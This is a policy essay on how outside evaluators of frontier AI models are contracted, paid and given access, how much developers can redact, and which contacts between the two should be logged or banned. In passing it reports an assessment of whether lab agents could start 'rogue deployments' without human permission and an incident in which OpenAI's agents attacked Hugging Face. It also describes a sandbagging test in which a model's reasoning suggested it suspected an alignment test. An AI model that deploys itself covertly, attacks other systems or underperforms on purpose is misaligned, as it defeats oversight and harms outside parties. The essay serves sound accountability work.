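The earlier June letter weakens that argument, because a developer that saw the Commerce Department shut down access to two models in ninety minutes may not feel free to decline a review. In August a federal judge also ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful. The judge called the measures, which included the Pentagon designating the company a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)).

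The ruling did not concern the framework, and there is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favor or punish anyone. Protect Democracy's request also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his causes, but it doesn't link any donation to a decision about a model. The group's better argument is that outsiders can't check how officials use the framework. A company left off the trusted-partner list can't learn the criteria, and a court can't easily review a decision it doesn't know about.

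Smaller developers complained that they had been left out. Unlike the companies at the White House meeting, much of the industry doesn't know what the framework requires. A startup that expects to build a covered model next year can't prepare for the review, and a security firm that wants early access doesn't know how to apply.

The complaint similarly argues that when the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could not know whether the federal review looked for the same failure. They might have been duplicating the government's work, or each side might have assumed the other had covered it.

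Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the framework's secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026), and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in a letter that Semafor reported first. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

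The good reasons for secrecy apply to the threshold and the trusted partners' names, but not to the rules on how long a review takes, who may speak to the reviewers and how a company can contest a result. The White House could publish the framework without the sensitive passages, along with the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them. It could release the names later, once the model is on general sale and early access no longer makes a partner a special target.

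### What a request can recover

A FOIA request can cover almost anything an agency has written down or saved, including emails, text messages, calendars, voicemail and meeting notes. Protect Democracy listed most of these in its letter, but requested only those that showed the framework's text, the companies involved or the legal authority. It did not ask for the companies' edits to the draft in either the original request or the narrowed version.

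Someone else could request those edits and would have a fair chance of getting at least part of them. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters from Native American tribes that were arguing for their own share of scarce water. Developers who edit the rules for reviewing their own models are in much the same position. The government could still claim that the edits contained classified information or confidential business information.

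The records a request can reach also depend on which agency receives it. Protect Democracy wrote to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but CAISI is in a different part of the department, NIST, so its agreements and test records would need a separate request. Protect Democracy also did not write to the National Security Agency, which decides which models are covered. FOIA does not apply to the President's closest advisers, so a conversation with them may leave no record that a requester can demand.

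FOIA doesn't cover records that only a developer holds, such as the messages in which the three companies agreed on their edits. It also doesn't require anyone to create a record. If an engineer had phoned a government tester on day 12 to dispute a score and the tester had made no note, the agency could truthfully say it had nothing to release. Federal records law requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, but an official can easily decide that a short call was neither.

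A contact log would fix that problem but create another for developers, because anyone can request a log in an agency's files. The exemptions would protect trade secrets and classified details, but they would not protect an entry merely because it showed a developer pressing for a better score. Some developers may therefore prefer to keep such conversations unrecorded, which is a reason to make the log a condition of the test rather than leave it to the tester's discretion.

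## Contracts between developers and independent evaluators

US freedom-of-information law does not cover emails between a developer and an independent evaluator unless a federal agency has copies. What the public learns about their contact therefore depends on the contract they sign and on what the evaluator chooses to publish. Most of the evidence on how these contracts work comes from METR, which has published a good deal about its own terms. During 2026, METR gained more control over its reports but saw important evidence that it could not publish.

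### What the contracts control

Most contracts start with confidentiality, which can cover the relationship between developer and evaluator as well as the model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which METR applies to unreleased models, its funding, and its relationships with developers.

Approval rights and redaction rights give a developer different powers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring missed 7 of 20 staged attacks, and calls the monitoring inadequate. A redaction right would let the company black out both numbers and the description of the attacks, but it would have to leave the word "inadequate". An approval right would let it hold up the whole report until the evaluator chose a milder word. An evaluator who needs the company's approval may even use the milder word in the first draft, without being asked.

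A redaction right can still do a lot of damage if it covers all non-public information, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. The report could end up stating a conclusion without any of the supporting evidence. The evaluator's best protection is a right to tell readers that material was redacted and whether the conclusion depended on it.

A contract may give the developer an advance draft of the evaluator's report, which allows time to point out mistakes and prepare a public reply. It may let the developer withdraw partway through the evaluation, with or without public disclosure. It may also provide for payment, in cash or as free use of the developer's models.

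### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered four rival companies under one set of terms. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

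The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed companies rather than particular models so that it could repeat the assessment on a schedule. Assessing companies also helps with private contact, because a company that doesn't need the result to launch a model has less reason to rush the evaluator.

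The companies cleared their non-public facts for release before METR wrote the public report, which gave them less chance to block a fact because of how METR used it. This protection was partial, since each company had already read its private report and could guess what the public one would say.

The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies saw a draft only a week before publication, which left little time to argue, and they could not stop the report if they failed to persuade METR.

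The option to leave silently is the weakest of the terms because it can bias the whole report even if no one edits the text. If five companies had started and the one with the worst monitoring had left, readers would have seen four fairly well-run companies and taken them as typical. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under these terms readers would have had no way to tell from the report.

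METR attributes both the silent exit and its high bar for contesting redactions to its need for good relationships with the companies. It noted a redaction in the report only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgment. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where those details were.

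The unflattering claims that METR dropped were weak and marginal, and a careful editor might have cut them anyway, so their omission is less worrying than it sounds. Readers probably lost more because METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A government deciding which company to inspect first, or an engineer deciding where to work, would want that comparison. Leaving it out also spares the weakest company from pressure to catch up.

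A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026, but it may have become less true since then, because several developers have publicly promised outside evaluation and few organizations can do it.

METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must tell the assessor and the public, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

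### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR had interviewed only one employee when it published its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

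METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Using a company's model to analyze that company's own records is hard to object to. But METR acknowledges that developers have also provided free access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering more generally. An evaluator that relies on free tokens for its everyday work would have something to lose from a quarrel with a developer, even if it never took cash.

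Donations fund METR, so losing a developer's money would hardly threaten it. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access to the internal data it studies, which donors cannot provide.

METR uses its general approach to risk assessment as the basis for its right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions. It published that approach on October 14, 2026, nine weeks into the Anthropic project. This right is narrower than a right to publish the evidence, but it stops a developer from removing the basis of a conclusion without readers knowing.

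The policy also improves on the pilot. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR decided whether a cut was important enough to mention. With Anthropic, it could disclose any use of redaction rights, whether or not the cuts affected a conclusion.

The day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The November assessment shows how far the company's secrets can limit the evidence evaluators share.

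### How much a reader can check

Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so METR added a table to its report showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. METR also describes some cuts where they occur in the text. It states that the table and notes together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but warns that some cuts are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

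The table is most useful for understanding the headline estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence for this is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, these scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

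METR also published a lower figure for the acceleration, 1.4 times, which it got by including models from every developer. It suggested that the figures might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A reader might reasonably settle on a figure below two, but the underlying scores for internal models still come from Anthropic.

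It is harder to check why progress sped up and whether it will continue. METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. A government trying to predict how fast AI will improve next year would need that analysis more than last year's rate.

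Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This is possible, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. The missing material might therefore make the findings more alarming or less. The uncertainty also makes the redactions more harmful, because a second expert is most likely to disagree with the first when the evidence is ambiguous.

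In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. They will generally have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. The November assessment meets this standard fairly well on the rate of progress but poorly on its likely future.

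### What the private version revealed

Inside access produced one finding that outsiders could not have reached. As part of the same project, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

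Anthropic's public wording may have been literally accurate, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But an outsider would not have guessed from that wording how close the estimate was. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish the comparison, since it could have redacted the figures. The episode is a good reason to give evaluators both the private and public versions of a company's report, and the right to describe important differences between them.

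A redaction right doesn't cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report, and readers can't see these omissions as they can see redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

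That review also shows why the underlying evidence matters. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. A reader with only Anthropic's summary would have had trouble noticing the miscount.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

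Anthropic refused on December 4 to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment, though it did not dispute METR's conclusions. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company objected that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White called the redactions a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

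The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print, but argued that this did not stop Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the better argument on Anthropic's stated reason. Anthropic worries that rivals might read the material, but they wouldn't see a confidential copy unless it leaked. A leak is a real risk, and members of Parliament may struggle to interpret data about model training. Both problems could be reduced if a technical adviser read the report on Anthropic's premises. METR presumably can't hand over the redacted evidence itself, because that would defeat the right it granted to Anthropic.

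### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI used different terms when METR and Redwood Research investigated how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the team, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher contracting with METR, took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no information important to the conclusions.

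OpenAI's larger influence was over the scope of the work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13, when many of the key events took place. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, also writes that OpenAI defined those dates as in scope for the incident. Redwood Research's copy of the report gives a longer range, June 26 to July 13. Both ranges end on July 13, so the outside investigators did not assess what OpenAI did in the days afterward, which the company covered in its own report.

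A limit on scope may be sensible when three people have six days. It can also exclude the most awkward question, and a redaction statement won't reveal that because there is no answer to redact. The report's list of dates at least shows readers where the investigation ended. Readers would learn more if the contract required the evaluator to state who chose the dates and which other questions it had wanted to investigate.

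The two investigations also influenced each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. OpenAI's 37-page report and METR and Redwood's 91-page report both came out on August 26. They were not produced in isolation, which matters when weighing the points on which they agree.

Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the report came close to the ideal of published evidence. The team described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That is a much stronger position than METR had with Anthropic in November. The subject may explain some of the difference, since a rival would probably learn less from the logs of an already public attack than from data about how a company trains its next model.

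A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, gets after an accident. If companies refused, the commenter thought the law should force them to grant it once an incident was severe enough. The comparison is fair on scope, since an airline can't choose which days of an accident the agency examines.

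### Terms compared

Apollo Research needs more than a model's answers to judge whether the model is deceiving anyone. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo let the model learn that a high score might get it blocked from release or retrained to lose the ability, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model kept answering correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control version. Apollo could not have found these signs from the answers alone.

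Apollo would be subject to OpenAI's usual review and approval of publications unless it negotiated other terms. By contrast, xAI paid for Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 but had no say over publication.

| Engagement | Access and payment | Developer's power over the report | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models, their reasoning and private company data | Could redact its own non-public facts, and could leave silently until it cleared the first one | Cuts that METR judged highly relevant |
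| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About fifteen interviews and internal data, with free tokens but no payment | Could redact any non-public information | Whether findings relied on redactions, with a table of missing evidence |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on site, no payment | Could redact, and limited the dates | The dates in scope and any important redactions |
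| OpenAI's general terms for outside assessors | Depends on the test, with payment or credit offered | Reviews and approves publication | Little, because the terms are confidential |
| Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 | Use of the model, with payment from xAI | None | That xAI paid |

People often ask first whether the developer paid, and by that measure METR looks more independent of Anthropic than Epoch was of xAI. But Epoch had more control over its text. It could keep that control because it was scoring a model on math problems and needed none of xAI's secrets. In these examples, evaluators who saw more private information also gave the developer more power over what they published. An evaluator that insists on Epoch's terms will probably have to work without the kind of evidence METR saw at Anthropic.

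### What developers want from outside testers

Developers accept the value of outside testing but want to decide when and how it happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that its member companies use or have considered. Under these practices, developers choose the timing and depth they expect to make outside assessments most informative, and they use the assessments to complement internal testing, not replace it.

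The Forum separates three jobs an assessor can do: confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to contracting than to independent review. A biologist who helps a company design a test of a model's weapons knowledge should talk to the company's engineers as much as possible, and readers should treat the result as the company's own. Contracts and reports ought to state which job the evaluator was doing, because the same private conversation can be harmless in one job and a problem in another.

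The Forum recommends repeated feedback between reviewers and developers when reviewers are judging a developer's full argument that its model is safe. It also finds that reviews of test methods help most early on, while the developer can still change the design. Both points are right, but following them makes a reviewer's independence harder to judge later, because a reviewer who suggested half of the changes may be reluctant to call the result inadequate.

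OpenAI is more specific about what evaluators should publish. In its May 2026 paper on outside evaluations, the company asks them to report the claim under test, the content of the test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, and the checks for misleading results, subject to security and confidentiality concerns. For tests of a model's maximum ability, it also wants reports to include the guidance evaluators followed. Since OpenAI gives evaluators such guidance, this would disclose some of the developer's technical help.

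The list doesn't cover other contact between developer and evaluator. A report could meet every item yet omit that the developer had disputed the main finding for three weeks, seen four drafts and removed a page. The gap is understandable because OpenAI was writing about how to make test scores valid. But the company hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards, and a standard with the same gap would leave readers unable to judge how much the developer had shaped the report.

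### What evaluators disclose about contact

Evaluators now disclose many of the basic facts about an engagement. METR often publishes the dates, the kind of access it had, the payment terms and the developer's power to redact. It also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, in which METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them.

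Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The ties are a reason for caution, but what METR has published about Anthropic's survey and early-warning threshold suggests that it can criticize the company. The objection about access is hard to answer under a voluntary arrangement. The shared building is a more practical problem, because people could discuss the same things over lunch there as on a formal call, and no contract term described so far would reveal those conversations.

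Evaluators disclose much less about what the two sides said to each other. The clearest exception is METR's practice of publishing two reviews when Anthropic revises a report while METR is reviewing it. METR (2026) did this for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the February report on automated research. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which criticisms changed after Anthropic responded, which is most of what they could learn about the argument from a contact log.

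Developers can also redact information about the contact itself. In a reply on LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed details left out of METR's report on GPT-5, including specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. That may well be true, but the missing context about the interim report concerned what METR had told OpenAI before publishing, and readers learned of that cut from a forum comment.

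Overlapping projects make contact between an evaluator and a developer harder to trace. While METR was assessing Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, it also published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 4.6, and a review of another part of the company's August risk report. The same people at Anthropic may have been answering questions about all three. If METR gave way on a sentence in one report while negotiating access for another, separate redaction statements would not show the connection. A single list of every current engagement with a developer, published after the models are released, would at least help readers look for such connections.

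## Which contacts to forbid or delay

Restrictions on contact are meant to prevent pressure that a log would only record afterward, but they can also block conversations needed for the test. Evaluators already follow a few restrictions voluntarily, and rules in other fields offer models for the rest.

### Test content and the choice of channel

Withholding test content is the easiest restriction to justify, because a developer that never sees the questions can't tune a model to them. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities and safeguards, keeps some tasks entirely private. For its other private tests, it withholds solutions and scoring from developers and reports only overall scores, so that they can't work out which tasks to improve on. It also regularly compares a model's results on the two sets, which would reveal a leak. In a piece that UK AISI summarizes, Canada's institute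 argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but hold back sensitive test data.

If developers never see the questions, they can't point out faulty ones. Faulty questions are common enough to matter, as FrontierMath showed. An outside expert who agrees to keep the questions secret could check them instead.

Sending all contact through one named person on each side would stop a developer from trying one tester after another until somebody agrees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends a dedicated liaison, a practice it takes from assessments in other industries, though mainly to save the developer's staff time.

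If all contact must go through the developer's liaison, the liaison learns which engineer admitted that a safeguard was weak. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, instead calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". This rule would also be nearly impossible to enforce in Anthropic's offices, where six METR employees now work on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Spot checks of email would miss a chat in the corridor. A better rule would require the developer to dispute results through its liaison but let the evaluator question anyone.

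### Comments on conclusions, and a quiet period

If a developer may comment on draft conclusions only in writing, it can't wear the evaluator down over a series of calls, and few people will put a threat in an email. When the transportation secretary phoned a labor board member about the air traffic controllers, the member similarly told him to file a written motion. An overseer could look for breaches by comparing drafts. If a conclusion changed and no written comment explains why, the developer probably spoke to the evaluator about it.

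Writing is slower than talking, and a company's lawyers may remove useful frankness from it. A misunderstanding that two people could clear up in ten minutes may take three rounds of letters. But written comments are easy to publish, and readers could use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact their review for METR. They changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check and made only minor edits after its feedback, some to wording and some to improve their methodology. Readers could tell whether the improvements in methodology were trivial or important if they could see the comments that prompted them.

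A quiet period goes further by barring new arguments for some time before the evaluator publishes or an agency decides. It protects the evaluator's staff when they are most tired and the developer's launch is closest. The FCC has such a period in the week before its commissioners meet. METR did nearly the reverse with its *Frontier Risk Report*, taking companies' comments on the draft in the final week. An evaluator could instead send the draft ten days before publication, take comments for five days, and then accept only written evidence of factual errors. The dates on successive drafts would reveal most breaches.

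The quiet period has to fit the length of the test. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A five-day quiet period would have taken up most of that week.

### Jobs, money and rival developers

Banning talk of jobs, funding and future access during a test would block very little that the test needs. The parties can settle the cost beforehand, and staff who aren't working on the test can schedule the next one. The ban would address a gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which includes a question about whether an evaluator's staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about whether they are negotiating to. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic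 during METR's autumn assessment of the company. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, and nothing suggests that the talks changed its findings. A stricter rule, like the one at the largest audit firms, would remove the person from the evaluation as soon as talks began. Breaches would be hard to detect during the evaluation, but a new hire's start date often reveals them later.

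A cooling-off period between jobs reduces the temptation to please a future employer and keeps former employees from reviewing their own work. Job moves are public, so breaches are easy to spot. But a waiting period also excludes expertise, because the people who best understand a developer's systems have often worked there. Financial auditing's one-year wait might be bearable for evaluators who leave for a developer. For people moving the other way, disclosure plus a ban on assessing their own past work would sacrifice less expertise. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, whereas the AEF-1 checklist of a METR report that covered OpenAI did not mention a former OpenAI employee's recent job.

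Equal access for rival developers would prevent favoritism, such as granting one company a rerun and refusing it to another. ACUS wants agencies to offer meetings on similar terms, without regard to viewpoint. But applying that rule literally would block tailored technical help, because an engineer won't explain a filter if competitors get the same explanation. Evaluators should therefore give every developer the same rerun conditions, time to comment and number of drafts, and keep the technical content of each discussion private. Only someone who could read the logs of several tests would notice a breach.

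A developer's rivals can also have a stake in its evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced it as an evaluator that would work inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists handle a similar problem sensibly by letting a guideline panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator partly owned by a rival could likewise run tests and leave the conclusions to others.

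### The day-12 call under three regimes

In the hypothetical example, the call on day 12 of a 30-day test was about a skipped filter. Correcting the problem raised the safeguards' score from 62% to 81%, and they scored 78% on new requests. How much such a call helps depends on the rules.

| | Free contact | Logged contact | No contact about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error | Corrected by day 14 | Corrected by day 14 | Still in the report on day 30 |
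| The deadline | Report on day 30 | Report on day 30, with perhaps 45 minutes of extra writing | Report on day 30, correction around day 33 |
| What outsiders see | Possibly just "81%" | All three scores and the reason for the rerun | "62%", then a public dispute |

If contact is unrestricted, the evaluator gets the right answer but might not tell anyone how. If the call later became public, the 81% figure would look like a favor to the developer, even though it was correct.

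If contact about results is forbidden, the developer doesn't see the interim score and can't dispute it until the report appears. The developer complains on day 31, and the evaluator needs two days to rerun the test. One benefit of the ban is that nobody could have pressured the evaluator over the score before publication. But the evaluator then has to raise the score in public just after the developer complained, which may damage trust more than a logged phone call would have.

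Logging does best here, but only because the error hurt the developer. Suppose instead that the test account had an extra filter that customers would never get, and the safeguards blocked 95% of the requests. The developer would have no reason to phone, and the mistake would go uncorrected under all three regimes.

A setup check would catch both mistakes. Before the evaluator calculates any score, the developer would confirm in writing that the test account matches the product. A ban on discussing results would then do much less harm. The evaluator would still depend on the developer's honesty, so someone should compare the test account's settings with the released product afterward.

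### Why technical help is the hardest to restrict

The day-12 error made a product look more dangerous than it was, but a badly configured test of a model's abilities makes the model look safer than it is. The developer may then release the model because of the result.

AISI listed ways to draw out a model's abilities, including better prompts, further training and software that lets the model use tools. In 2024 it admitted that it was far from drawing out as much as a determined attacker could. The developer's engineers often know which methods work on their model, and outsiders have little time to find out. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for testing most models. If every technical question had to go through a liaison and took a business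 day to answer, five questions in a row would take up a quarter of a 20-day test and all of a one-week test.

AISI uses separate tasks for drawing out a model's ability and for measuring it, because practicing on the test tasks would inflate the score. The same separation could allow this help without letting it shape the result. Developers could help freely with the practice tasks, and the evaluator would then fix its setup and run the final tasks, which the developer had never seen. A developer hoping for a low danger score could still give mediocre advice, a problem that one item on METR's checklist for Anthropic addressed.

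Better access can also replace some conversations. One kind of access that Charnock and colleagues describe lets evaluators see how each safety filter responds to a request. An evaluator with that access could have noticed on the first day that the second filter never responded, and nobody would have needed to phone.

Developers hesitate to give evaluators deeper access because what they share could leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defense think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts. It describes a standoff in which developers limit access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. Its proposed controls include limiting access to a fixed time and to what the evaluator's task requires. Google funded the work, which is a reason to check whether it exaggerates developers'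 worries, but it argues for making deeper access workable.

The worries have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and spent more on security.

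### An exception for urgent safety findings

Some findings can't wait for a liaison or the end of a quiet period. OpenAI could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day only because CAISI reported them promptly. In the July 2026 hacking exercise, AISI told OpenAI about a problem six days after its monitoring first detected it. AISI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened, but no contact rule should add to the delay.

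A workable exception might have five parts:

1. It applies when either side has reason to think that waiting for the next permitted contact could lead to serious harm, inside or outside the test.
2. That side tells the other immediately, through any channel, and gives it whatever it needs to contain the danger.
3. Neither side uses the conversation to discuss the score, the wording of the report or the launch date.
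4. The evaluator saves its results as they stood before the conversation, so that a quick repair can't erase the original finding.
5. Whoever made contact writes a short note the same day and a full log entry within two business days. Both go to an overseer or, until one exists, to a second evaluator bound to secrecy.

The ban on discussing the score resembles a limit in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers sharing threat information but not debating what it means. The requirement for a same-day note follows the FCC's rule for its quiet week.

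A developer could abuse the exception by calling an ordinary complaint urgent, so the overseer should check what each urgent call led to. A real emergency will usually leave other traces, such as a stopped test, a repair or a warning to someone at risk.

The developer might also ignore the warning. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards, which would let the evaluator take the warning to the board. Contracts should also let the evaluator warn outsiders in danger without asking permission, as AISI did when it notified GitHub. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects evaluators inside the company to be able to report incidents, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how they should report their findings.

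### Changing who pays, who chooses and who grants access

Even if both sides obeyed all these rules, the developer could still choose the evaluator, pay it and end its access. An evaluator that knows this can feel pressure without any private contact. Several proposals try to remove the evaluator's dependence on the developer instead.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) favor a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN explains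 why such changes appeal to people. He expects that a "pay-for-play business" will always look biased, and he wants accreditors to oversee the evaluators.

The main weakness of a common fund is that fees may not be what makes evaluators dependent on developers. METR took no payment for its Anthropic assessment but still depended on the company for access. Donations can also come from people with a stake in a developer. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, though nothing from the companies themselves, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. A common fund would not necessarily replace such gifts. The fund would also be small compared with private deals. Anthropic and Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as an evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1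 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

Assigning evaluators would also take the choice away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect industry fees and match auditors to audits. An auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't choose to hire them again. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where a set of reforms that included random assignment made pollution audits more honest.

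But developers would choose whether to pay the fees, so a company that disliked its auditor might be able to leave. Making participation compulsory would fix that, but it would also make political misuse of the clearinghouse more harmful. Whoever controlled the clearinghouse could send a harsh auditor to a company out of favor, and the proposal itself warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies.

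A legal right of access would answer the objection from Gyges that Anthropic can shut METR out at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, uses the resident inspectors at nuclear plants as a model. Both comparisons favor a legal right, because bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work for the government and a company can't make them leave. The EU's AI Office already has a right of access, and Illinois will give one to auditors in 2028, though the developer will still choose the auditor.

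Developers can fairly object that a broad right of access would expose their secrets to more people, some with weaker security than their own. A law also can't make an engineer speak freely, and a company forced to admit inspectors may send lawyers to every meeting.

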